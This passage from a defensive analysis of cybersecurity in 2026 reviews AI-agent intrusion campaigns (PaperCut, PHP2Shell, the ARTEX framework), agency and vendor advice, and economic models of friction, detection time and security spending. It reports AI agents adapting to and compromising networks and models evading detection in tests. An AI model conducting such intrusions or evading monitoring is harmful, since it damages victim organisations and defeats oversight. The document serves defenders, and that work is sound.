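Limiting exposure would also have worked, even against the first attackers to know about the flaws. A print server rarely needs to be reachable from the whole internet, and the second company, Blackpoint, advised customers to restrict web access to it. In one attempt, a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the server, blocked the attack.

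The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. GreyNoise concludes that traditional hardening still helps, and some of the twelve had made the attack easy by running the print server with administrator rights over the whole network or by not installing patches from 2021. The low count also partly reflects how far the attacker had got when GreyNoise stopped watching, so it doesn't show that the other 383 had good containment. The attacker collected credentials from 280 of the 440 systems and often did not use them. Where the attacker did take full control, it took between five and 144 minutes.

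In 2001, Code Red infected about 800 times as many machines as the PaperCut attack, without any AI. But Code Red did the same thing to every machine, while the PaperCut agents could adapt to each network they entered, which used to require a skilled person for every victim. The four hours of preparation are also a real change compared with the median of 22 days to build an exploit in the 2017 RAND study, though having a patch to compare against makes the job much easier.

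### The PHP attacks

About 70 percent of websites run on PHP, including every WordPress site. The attempt that Amazon's decoys caught on 17 October 2026 targeted one of two serious PHP flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, which the PHP team patched on 21 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) provides independent evidence of early attacks, reporting that OffSeq's decoys received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the patches. Those decoys could record attempts but could not be broken into, so they can't show whether any attacks succeeded.

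Reports of what happened next disagree. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the patches came out, while a later SC Media UK headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, suggests that few attempts had succeeded. Both could be right, since scanning thousands of sites is easier than exploiting them reliably. OffSeq saw only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours. Attackers had done real harm by 28 October, when *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

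Patching could not have stopped the attempts before 21 October. Reducing exposure was not much use either, because a public website has to accept requests from strangers. Some owners took their sites offline, which works but leaves the business without a website. Others changed settings to block the most likely route. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard as saying that the only real mitigation was to patch.

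During those four days, no defence in common use would reliably have kept an attacker out of a PHP site that stayed online, but containment would still have limited the damage. An attacker who gets in this way has the permissions of the PHP program, so an intruder in the wholesaler's shop could read customer orders but could not reach payroll if the company had kept it separate from the shop.

The early attempts are not evidence of AI use, because attackers were already using zero-days against Google in 2009, and somebody leaked the PHP flaws before the patch was ready.

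### ARTEX and other agent frameworks

The PaperCut attacker had to put together a set of tools. ARTEX, which appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026, provides a ready-made set. It is an agent framework, meaning software that gives a language model the tools, memory and instructions to carry out a long task. It is officially for security testers. On 8 October its developer said that criminals had abused it, but denied responsibility. The developer later removed it, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

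The FBI warned in November that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical skill could run several at once. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and states were using it. By 5 December, FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) was describing campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI here.)

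Other investigators describe a similar problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published at the end of October, gives advice from Google and Mandiant on responding to such intrusions. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), written for the cloud security company Wiz, reports "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over the previous three weeks. These two sources are not independent, because Wiz works with Google's threat researchers as an internal partner. Wiz also sells protection against such attacks. The FBI's warnings are stronger evidence that the problem is widespread, because the FBI has its own investigations and nothing to sell.

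Too little is public about most ARTEX victims to say what would have stopped each attack. The FBI aims its advice particularly at organisations with internet-facing applications, self-service portals and connections to suppliers, which suggests that exposure matters. McCarthy and Ramati describe the attacks as noisy, so a monitoring team has a fair chance of noticing one, but the team may have less than three hours to act, at any time of day.

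### Can anyone count the attacks?

Amazon's decoys recorded a rise of about 800 percent in attempted attacks on AI systems in six months, according to *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026). One agent attempted an intrusion almost unaided in 12.7 minutes. The percentage does not establish whether attacks overall have become wider, because it covers only attacks on AI systems, whether by people or by AI. Companies have been installing many more such systems, so attackers may have moved to them from other targets. Decoys also count attempts, and a single agent can generate thousands of requests without getting into anything.

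A proper attack rate needs the number of successful intrusions and the number of organisations at risk, counted the same way before and after the jump. None of the cases provides these counts. In the PaperCut case, we know of 395 victims of one attacker, but not how many similar organisations other attackers breached that week or would have breached in 2024. Mandiant's yearly figures come closer, but they cover only organisations that hired Mandiant or came to its attention, and the latest edition ends with 2025.

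It is also hard to know when an attacker used AI. Investigators could reconstruct the PaperCut campaign because the attacker had left a directory of working files open to the internet. Some ARTEX attacks can be recognised because their web requests include "artex", but the FBI notes that attackers may change this. Careful attackers will, and their intrusions will then look like ordinary ones. There is also a bias towards overreporting AI use, because AI is in the news and a breached company may prefer to blame a very advanced attacker. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist. If he is right, counting "AI attacks" separately will soon stop being useful, and the number of successful intrusions of any kind will matter more.

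## What are defenders now told to change, and what to keep?

Almost everyone who has published a plan since April tells organisations to patch faster and to prepare for intruders who get in before the patch. Their plans differ on what to do first, how to measure progress and how much of the work to hand to AI.

### The Cloud Security Alliance and SANS briefing

On 12 April, five days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Cloud Security Alliance and SANS, a security training organisation, published a plan for companies, *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (Evron, Mogull and Lee, 2026). It is written for the security chief who "needs to walk into a room Monday morning with a credible plan". About 250 security chiefs edited the text live. The contributors included Google's security chief and former cybersecurity leaders from CISA and the NSA.

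The briefing had so many experienced editors that it is a good record of what the profession thought in April, before anyone could tell how well its advice would work.

Evron and colleagues say the basics still apply. They add eleven priority actions and divide the work between the coming week, the next 45 days and the next 12 months. One task for the first week is to start using AI to look for flaws in the company's own code, which costs little to start and is easy to stop. A larger task is to set up "VulnOps", a permanent operation for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. This is a change in priorities because it permanently commits staff and money but leaves the network unchanged.

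In a follow-up on network design, the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to segment their networks, keep valuable data in fewer places and put several barriers one behind another, such as separate firewalls at different layers of the same application. It also notes that changing one firewall rule in a complex network can take weeks or months. A company with that problem has to fix its approval process before it can make many of the other changes.

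Evron and colleagues admit that some of their advice conflicts. An AI search of the company's code produces many findings, and the engineers who have to fix them may also have to install a record number of suppliers' patches. If an update contains a backdoor like the one in SolarWinds, installing every update immediately also lets the backdoor in sooner. Dividing the work into a week, 45 days and a year sets the order of the jobs, but a small team may still be unable to do them all.

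Some of those behind the briefing have a commercial interest in security. Evron runs Knostic, which sells security for AI systems, and the Cloud Security Alliance and SANS both sell training. This is a reason for some caution about the advice to adopt AI quickly, but it gives little reason to doubt the advice to patch systems and segment networks.

### The UK's National Cyber Security Centre

On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Software makers have spent decades putting off security work, which he calls technical debt. He expects AI to expose so many of the resulting flaws so quickly that suppliers will have to rush out fixes, which their customers will then have to install.

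Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports advice that organisations should first find out what they expose to the internet, then work inwards from the edge of the network. If they can't update everything, they should update the exposed systems first and critical security systems next. They should bring old systems that no longer get patches back into support, or replace them.

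The NCSC also wants organisations to turn on automatic updates, preferably "hot patches" that install without interrupting the service. Where that is impossible, managers should decide in advance how much disruption they will accept. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* adds that some legacy technology may no longer be viable.

Most of this is a faster version of older advice. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* shows that the NCSC was already recommending automatic updates in early 2024, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. That guidance also made the business, not its security team, responsible for the risk of not updating a system. The wholesaler with the WordPress shop could have adopted the policy two years before Mythos Preview.

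In the Risky Business podcast *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse said that patching faster would not be enough on its own, and that organisations would also have to expose less to the internet and make better decisions about architecture.

Vendors found support for their own products in the NCSC's advice. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security told Computer Weekly that companies should consider remote browser isolation, which Menlo sells and which runs web pages somewhere other than the user's computer. He had a good example in Firefox, where Mozilla had just fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, against 22 found by an earlier Claude model. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users got those fixes without buying anything, but isolation would help with flaws that Mozilla hasn't fixed yet.

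### Can defenders keep the advantage?

Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, argues that frontier AI gives defenders a chance to outpace criminals because it quickly exposes weak fundamentals, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use the same tools on their products. In the meantime, flaws become easier and cheaper to exploit.

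The wholesaler cannot ensure that condition is met, because it can install what WordPress releases but cannot control how thoroughly the makers of the plugins it uses check their code.

By November Horne was more worried about the next few months. He warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). He said AI had not invented new ways to attack. By then suppliers were fixing flaws at a record rate, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month, so part of his condition was being met.

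Later that month the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). In its view, established practice still works, but organisations that neglect the basics have less margin for error.

A week later the AI Security Institute announced that two models had beaten Zero Energy, and the NCSC changed its tone in a new post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as reducing what the organisation exposes to the internet and patching within hours.

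The two posts are compatible, because the November post describes attacks that investigators have seen and the December post responds to a test of what newer models can do. An organisation that fixed every weakness in the November post would be well protected against current attackers, but it would know much less about its chances against a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The December advice also makes the wholesaler's new three-day patching deadline look slow, and a deadline of a few hours is realistic only if nobody has to approve each patch.

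### Singapore, New Zealand and the Five Eyes

CSA Singapore divides its April advice into immediate and longer-term measures. It tells organisations to immediately fix their backlog of serious flaws on internet-facing systems, require a second login factor on administrative pages, disconnect test servers they can't control, and close unused accounts. Surprisingly, it lists shorter patch cycles as a longer-term measure, alongside network segmentation.

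This order makes sense because a team can clear a backlog by working late for a few weeks, but permanently faster patching requires quicker approvals and somewhere to test the patches. CSA Singapore also tells organisations to treat critical patches "as urgent security incidents rather than routine maintenance tasks". NIST's 2022 guide compared patching to preventive maintenance, so this is a change in doctrine even though the work is familiar.

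New Zealand's advice became more pessimistic after its April questions for senior leaders. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 18 June for the people who run networks, says that organisations "should assume that they will be compromised". It recommends minimum security standards, several layers of defence, monitoring and a good incident plan. An organisation that already has these could accept the new assumption and change very little.

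NCSC New Zealand also calls reducing internet exposure one of the most effective ways to cut the number of exploits aimed at an organisation. The first step is to list every system and identify which are reachable from the internet. Many of Code Red's victims would probably have been unable to do this.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a joint alert in June that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Among US agencies, the FBI has given the most specific warnings about current attacks, in its alerts on ARTEX.

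### The case for keeping the fundamentals

In the SecurityWeek article *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, Goldfarb (2026) recommends continuity. He argues that even "virtual patching", which means blocking attacks on a flaw before anyone has fixed the software, comes down to defence in depth and good application security. Goldfarb has worked for F5, which sells firewalls that do virtual patching, so his employer could profit from this advice.

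Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-hunting company Bugcrowd, accepts in *Dichotomies* (2026) that language models are a step change in technology, but he expects no change in "focus or fundamentals", only more tempo and urgency. One of his reasons is that, besides software flaws, attackers use misplaced passwords, configuration mistakes and excessive trust between systems, which he considers easier to attack and harder to fix at scale. The FortiGate break-ins support his point because they needed no new flaw.

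In April, Ellis (2026) had written about why defenders are slow. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* points out that an attacker's model does not need a change board's approval or a budget for next year. Together, his two essays suggest keeping the controls and changing how the organisation makes decisions. That may be a bigger change than "tempo" implies, because approval boards exist partly to prevent a bad patch from stopping the business. If the board no longer meets first, somebody has to accept that risk.

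In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who triggered WannaCry's kill switch, objects to vendors who say that AI has made attacks automatic and that only AI can stop them. Worms such as Slammer were automatic long before AI agents, and language models are slow by comparison. He says WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He adds that most criminals buy ready-made services and have little reason to build something with AI, and that the defences against even the fastest attacks are not new and don't depend on AI.

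Hutchins is right about raw speed, and his account of criminals' habits draws on more than ten years of studying their systems. But those worms could not adapt to each network as the PaperCut agents did. He published his article on 3 September, the day after the last recorded PaperCut break-in, and wrote that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet". The NCSC says the marked rise it reported began that same month. Most attackers may still not be using AI, but his description of the trend was already becoming outdated when he published it.

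### The case for mitigation first

Dick O'Brien of Symantec told a conference in Dublin on 11 November that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". According to Coker, he advised them to stop measuring their average time to patch and start measuring their average time to mitigate, which is how long they take to stop an exploit from doing harm. He wants mitigations in place before anyone knows about a particular flaw.

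O'Brien relies on the Zero Day Clock's forecast that the time to exploit will soon be a minute. That forecast comes from a curve fitted to poor early data, but he doesn't need it to make his point. Attackers used one of the PHP2Shell flaws before a patch existed, and O'Brien notes that the first reported attempts after disclosure came within 19 minutes. No organisation that tests its patches could have been ready by then.

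His other example is an attack in September on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about flaws in their systems. AI agents carried out the attack after the initial break-in. According to Symantec's analysis, detection took 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. O'Brien concludes that people cannot compete with an attacker working at machine speed.

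Staffing is a more ordinary explanation that also fits the figures. The alarm worked quickly, but about two-thirds of the total time passed before anyone responded. Having somebody on call could have saved most of those 19 hours, and that is a change to settings. The response might still have been too slow, because attackers with similar tools have taken control of a network in well under an hour, but the case is better evidence about staffing than about how fast a prepared team can react.

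O'Brien recommends five measures to start on now:

- Block suspicious behaviour by programs.
- Let only approved programs run.
- Give every AI agent and access token the fewest permissions it needs.
- Inspect data before it leaves a device.
- Tie every action by an AI agent to a named person.

Two of the five mainly protect a company from its own AI agents, so they would do little for a company whose web server has a flaw. Letting only approved programs run is a stricter change, but it would not have prevented the first stage of the wp2shell attack, in which WordPress, an approved program, created the intruder's account. Behaviour blocking would have been more likely to catch what the intruder did next.

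Symantec sells software that blocks suspicious behaviour and inspects outgoing data. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of AI*, on the company's blog, uses the same slogan, and another post there, *Frontier AI Just Made the Race to Patch Vulns That Much Harder*, recommends endpoint protection among other measures. O'Brien may still be right about the patching window, since government agencies with nothing to sell also tell organisations to assume compromise. Symantec's commercial interest is a better reason to question his choice of measures. His five measures omit segmentation, which would have limited the damage in several of the worst earlier attacks.

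### Same actions, different names

Sorting the advice by level shows how much of it overlaps.

| Who | Settings | Priorities | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues; Cloud Security Alliance | Patch continuously | Permanent VulnOps | Segmentation, barriers in series |
| UK's NCSC, per Computer Weekly | Automatic updates, exposed systems first | Basic controls, checks on suppliers | Replacement of unsupported systems |
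| CSA Singapore | Critical patches handled as incidents | Second login factor, monitoring | Segmentation, zero trust |
| NCSC New Zealand | Frequent patching | Monitoring, incident plans, training | Fewer systems on the internet |
| O'Brien, per Coker | Target for time to mitigate | Behaviour blocking, data inspection | Only approved programs run |

Goldfarb's "virtual patching" is a mitigation in O'Brien's sense. The filter that WordPress hosts used to block the wp2shell attack in July could be described as either Goldfarb's defence in depth or O'Brien's assuming exploitation. CSA Singapore and O'Brien both recommend granting fewer permissions, though Singapore lists this as immediate hygiene and O'Brien as part of a new mindset.

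Illumio, which sells segmentation software, takes both positions in one blog post. It quotes a speaker who says the fundamentals of security haven't changed, then argues that the most important measure is how far a breach can spread. The two positions are consistent if segmentation counts as a fundamental.

### Where they really disagree

The choice of measure matters more than the names. Under the NCSC's policy of updating by default, somebody has to justify leaving a system unpatched. A company that uses O'Brien's measure, time to mitigate, can report success as soon as it has put a filter in front of the flaw. In the first hours of wp2shell, attackers could get round nearly every such filter, so the company could have reported a fast response while its shop was still open to attack. Average time to patch has the opposite weakness, because it can look excellent in a company where one stolen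 password gives access to everything.

If the wholesaler can pay for only one project this quarter, the May advice from the UK's NCSC points towards automatic updates for the shop, while O'Brien would spend the money on limiting what an attacker could do with an exploit. Automatic updates are probably the better first purchase, because they are cheap and would have stopped the PaperCut attacker. But they would not have protected a PHP site during the four days between the first known attempt and the patch, so the wholesaler still needs the second project.

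The sharpest disagreement is over using AI to find vulnerabilities, and it does not follow the division between patching and mitigation. Evron and colleagues want companies to have AI examine their code within a week. The UK's NCSC told organisations not to rush. It asks them to decide first what they want to achieve and to consider the legal, security and staffing risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. NCSC New Zealand takes a middle position. It advises running the AI in an isolated test environment with few permissions, and says the search is useful only to an organisation that can deal with the results.

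Dave Chismon, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more sceptical about letting AI agents defend live systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that he considers these agents not yet ready to rely on and thinks organisations should keep improving security "the traditional way". He means agents that change firewalls and install patches, where a mistake can take the company offline. Searching a copy of the source code is much safer, so he and Evron disagree less than they seem to.

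### What have organisations done?

The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, asked firms how they were using and preparing for frontier AI, and published their answers without adding new rules. Firms said that AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than they could respond. The delays came afterwards, when people had to confirm that a flaw was real, write or test the fix, get an emergency change approved and prove that the problem was gone. In some cases experts rejected a substantial share of the findings, but the rest still put considerable pressure on the teams that had to fix them.

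This supports the NCSC's caution more than Evron's one-week deadline, at least for companies with no spare engineers. Some firms started with a small, targeted trial, which showed them where their process got stuck before they expanded the search.

Several firms also changed how they decide what to fix. Many organisations rank flaws by severity and leave the minor ones for later, but AI models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. These firms now give more weight to where an attack could lead and which services it would disrupt, which they can do with the same tools. Others have started asking suppliers whether they use AI to look for flaws and how quickly they can fix what they find.

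Firms told the FCA that basic practices had become more important, which fits Goldfarb's view. They also said that separate controls needed to work together as one architecture, which is closer to a redesign. The FCA does not describe any firm that has rebuilt its network because of AI, which is unsurprising after a few months because a rebuild takes years. The reported changes are mostly to settings and priorities.

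The review gives no numbers, so "several firms" could mean five or fifty. The firms were also describing themselves to their regulator, so they had reason to sound prepared. Banks and insurers have larger security budgets than most companies. If they are short of people to fix flaws, a wholesaler with a part-time administrator is probably worse off.

NHS England instead ordered nearly all its public source code to be made private by 11 May because AI could now find flaws in it, according to Steelwise's *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave*, a blog post critical of the decision. Hiding the code may slow an attacker who hasn't seen it, but it doesn't fix the flaws, and anyone who copied the code before the deadline can still search it.

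## Which defences depend on attacks being expensive?

When NHS England hid its source code, it slowed attackers down without removing any flaws. This kind of protection, which works by making an attack tedious, slow or costly, is called friction. A hard barrier blocks a route of attack regardless of the attacker's effort, as long as its assumptions hold. Cheap AI labour should weaken friction more than it weakens barriers, and three simple models help to work out when that matters.

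### Friction and hard barriers

Running a remote-login service on an unusual port is friction, because an attacker can try all 65,535 ports. Login codes sent by text message are also friction, because a thief can intercept them with some effort. A login key locked inside a piece of hardware is a hard barrier, because nobody can copy it remotely. The absence of any network path between two systems is also a hard barrier.

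All four examples appear in Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (10 April 2026), which calls friction "much less effective" against an attacker who can grind through the tedious steps. Three days earlier, in their account of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits, Carlini and colleagues wrote more cautiously that defences relying mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker". Anthropic says it ranked the 10 April advice by which controls it had seen hold and which it had seen degrade, but it published no figures. A direct test would be to run the same model against the same network with and without the friction.

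### Most controls are a mixture

Carlini and colleagues name two hard barriers in the Linux kernel. One is KASLR, which loads the kernel at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what is where. But they also describe Mythos Preview getting past KASLR several times, usually by first using a second flaw to read the address. In one case the kernel exposed the address by design. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) lists address randomisation in general among measures that turn a mass attack into one needing work on each target, which makes KASLR sound much more like friction than a hard barrier.

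The other barrier, W^X, stops a program from running code in memory that it can also write to. It blocks that route completely, but the FreeBSD exploit took a longer one by reusing instructions already in the kernel.

Expiring access tokens, which Anthropic also counts as hard barriers, work only if they expire before an attacker can exploit them. A token valid for an hour is useless to a thief who needs a day to exploit it, but the PaperCut agents sometimes took over a whole network in five minutes.

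Rate limits, which Anthropic lists as friction, can be stronger than they look. If a door has a fixed four-digit code and allows five guesses an hour, trying every code takes 83 days, and a six-digit code takes 23 years. No model can shorten those times, because the defender sets the rate of guessing. But if the system counted guesses separately for each internet address, an attacker could get round the limit by using thousands of addresses.

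Barriers can also contain flaws. Cloud companies rely on virtual machine monitors to isolate customers who share hardware. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one, even though it was written in a memory-safe language, but could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. On the Zero Energy range, a router mistake opened unintended network paths.

Defenders usually respond to imperfect barriers by adding more of them. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N attackers gets past n independent barriers, each of which fails with probability p:

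L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each of five barriers fails one time in ten, a single attacker gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attackers gets through is about 1 percent. Ten times as many attackers raise the chance to almost 10 percent, but a sixth barrier brings it back to 1 percent. Lohn finds this reassuring. But if better tools let each of the original 1,000 attackers beat each barrier half the time, a breach of five barriers is practically certain, and getting the chance below 1 percent takes 17 barriers in total.

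The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently. If beating one barrier doubles the chance of beating the next, the original 1 percent becomes 15 percent. That could easily happen in a company where one administrator password opens several barriers.

### When does an attack pay?

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research starts from the observation that most people ignore most security advice and most of them come to no harm. His explanation is that criminals have to make a profit. An attack is worth making only if

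p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and C the cost of an attempt. The cost includes finding a victim and turning access into money.

If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, the target has to be worth more than $200,000 for the attack to be profitable. If the cost falls to $100, the target only has to be worth more than $2,000. Suppose a criminal could extort $30,000 from the wholesaler with the WordPress shop. An attempt would bring in $1,500 on average, which is far less than the old cost but 15 times the new one. The wholesaler's defences are no worse than before, but criminals now have a reason to exploit their weaknesses.

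Herley adds that criminals can't see in advance who is worth attacking. Suppose a success brings in $200,000, but only one company in 10,000 is a viable target. At $10,000 an attempt, the criminal needs one success in 20 to break even, which requires a visible sign about 500 times as common among viable targets as among other companies. By comparison, Herley's figures imply that a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. At $100 an attempt, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the sign has to be only five times as common. Below $20 an attempt, the criminal can profit by attacking every company.

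That undermines Herley's suggestion, reasonable in 2016, that defenders could neglect attacks that need individual effort and have few viable victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes the same argument using dogs' names. Knowing the name of a user's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. A cheap model that can read a million public profiles could make the names worth collecting.

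AI may also raise what attackers gain from an attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for passwords in half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct. The scanner cost $1.50 to run and the model $60 to $100, so at 2025 prices each extra password had to be worth more than about 40 cents to justify using the model. Models of the same quality have since become much cheaper.

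*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) concludes that for over a decade, security has depended on a shortage of skilled attackers. It also points out that an AI agent can make money even if most of its attempts fail, because failures cost so little.

Herley's model covers only people who attack for profit, so it does not apply to NotPetya, whose makers wanted to do damage. It also needs values for p and G that a defender can only guess at. Cheaper break-ins do not remove a criminal's other costs. In Herley's account, thieves with stolen bank passwords are short of money mules, the people who pass on the stolen funds, and an AI model that finds flaws does not ease that shortage. The PaperCut attacker often left stolen credentials unused, which would fit a bottleneck after the break-in, though the attacker may have run out of time.

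Friction can still be useful under the model. If the wholesaler could raise the cost of an attempt from $100 to $2,000, another attack would be unprofitable, but raising it to $300 would achieve nothing. Computing for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, so even substantial hardening may not add enough. Reducing the attacker's gain is safer because it works whatever an attempt costs. The wholesaler could keep good backups, since Herley notes that ransomware works best against people without them, and it could delete old customer records.

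### Can the defender respond in time?

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, proposed measuring all protection in time, as makers of bank vaults do. In the model that Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out for practitioners, a system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is the time an attacker needs to break through, D the time the defender needs to detect the attack and R the time needed to stop it.

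Suppose an intruder needs 72 hours to get from the wholesaler's shop server to payroll (P). The monitoring service takes eight hours to notice the intrusion (D), and the staff take another 16 to remove the intruder (R). D + R is 24 hours, so payroll is safe. If AI agents cut P to six hours and D + R stays at 24, the intruder has access to payroll for 18 hours before the staff remove them.

The company can compensate by working faster. If someone is on call and allowed to disconnect machines without a meeting, the company might detect an intruder in one hour and respond in three. That total of four hours is back within the limit, but by only two hours. If P kept halving every year, it would fall below four hours after seven months.

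If P falls to one hour instead, the staff would have to detect and remove every intruder within an hour, on any night of the year. A small company can't do that, so it has to raise P by changing the design, for instance by leaving no route from the shop to payroll.

The September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure shows how hard it can be to get D + R below six hours. The total there was more than 28 hours, which is safe if P is 72 hours. Even if somebody had responded as soon as the alarm went off, it would have been over nine hours, because containment was also slow. If P were six hours, the institute would have needed faster containment as well as someone on call.

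Recent attacks and tests suggest that design can affect P more than the attacker's skill does. When the PaperCut agents managed to take control of a network, they did so within 144 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra, probably a much stronger model than theirs, needed 15.4 hours on the hardened Zero Energy range. The comparison is rough because the starting points and goals were different.

Lohn has a version of the model for a defender who relies on delay. His reassuring point in 2019 was that defenders can be slower than attackers if they add layers to make up the difference. To catch intruders in time, the number of defences has to exceed the time it takes to discover and expel an intruder divided by the time it takes to break one defence. If expelling an intruder takes 24 hours and breaking each defence takes four, the defender needs more than six defences. If agents break each one in 20 minutes,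 the defender needs more than 72, and few companies could add the extra 66. The alternative is to discover and expel intruders within two hours.

Schwartau argues that nobody can measure the strength of a network's protection, so a cautious defender should set P to zero and look only at the exposure, D + R. The model is a jeweller's shop with a plate-glass window. The window protects nothing, the alarm goes off after a second and the police take two minutes, so the owner should ask how much a thief can carry off in 121 seconds. On this view, the defender should always speed up detection and response. But the loss also depends on the shop's design, since a thief gets much less if the best stones are in a safe.

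A more serious problem is that the model treats detection as certain. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion about half the time. An undetected intruder has no D, so an average over only the intruders who set off an alarm will look much too good.

Real timings are also scarce. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database, and only 150 had an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average in those cases. Only five incidents had an exact time for the theft of data, and in the four that allow a comparison, the thief had finished before the victim noticed. The database omits most intrusions that were stopped early, so it makes defenders look slower than they are. Even so, many organisations were failing Schwartau's test long before AI agents existed.

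### How much is a control still worth?

The third model, by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, is about money. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and L the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. One of their two standard functions, in its simplest form, says that spending z dollars reduces the chance of success to

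S(z) = v / (1 + αz)

where α measures how effective the spending is. If α is 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the risk, and each further dollar does less. The company wants to maximise the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

vL − vL / (1 + αz) − z

The best point is where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αvL / (1 + αz)² = 1, and so z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

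If αvL is 1 or less, the best amount to spend is zero.

A jump in attackers' capability can affect this formula in two ways. More attackers or costlier breaches raise the expected loss. Attackers who are better at getting past a particular control lower α, because each dollar spent on that control now buys less protection.

| Situation | Expected loss with no further spending | Cost of halving the risk | Best amount to spend |
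|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss four times as high | $1.6 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Control half as effective | $400,000 | $200,000 | $83,000 |
| Control a quarter as effective | $400,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Both: four times the loss, a quarter of the effect | $1.6 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |

If the expected loss quadruples, the company should triple its spending on the same control. It should stop spending on the control if the control loses three-quarters of its effect, even though the company is in just as much danger as before.

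In this function, the best amount to spend rises less than in proportion to the expected loss only when αvL is at least 4, which is where the table starts. At half that level, with an expected loss of $200,000, the best amount is about $41,000. If the expected loss then doubles to $400,000, the best amount rises to almost two and a half times as much. Small firms that attackers used to ignore may well be in this position.

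In the last row, the control has become much less effective, but the stakes are so high that the company should spend more on it than ever if it has nothing better. Spending and remaining losses together come to $1.2 million. A redesign that restored the old effectiveness would reduce that total to $700,000, so it is worth up to $500,000 for each period it lasts. That figure is more useful than the optimal spending on a failing control.

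Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two functions they studied, the optimal security investment never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed another function that meets all their conditions but requires almost 50 percent, and he got close to 100 percent by slightly relaxing one condition. Willemson also objects that there is no reason to think either original function describes a real system. The numbers in the table are therefore illustrations, and 37 percent is not a safe budget limit.

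The model also assumes one company, one threat, one period and a manager who is indifferent to risk. It assumes the company can buy security a dollar at a time, but half a network redesign may protect nothing. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that a fixed cost makes more investments uneconomic.

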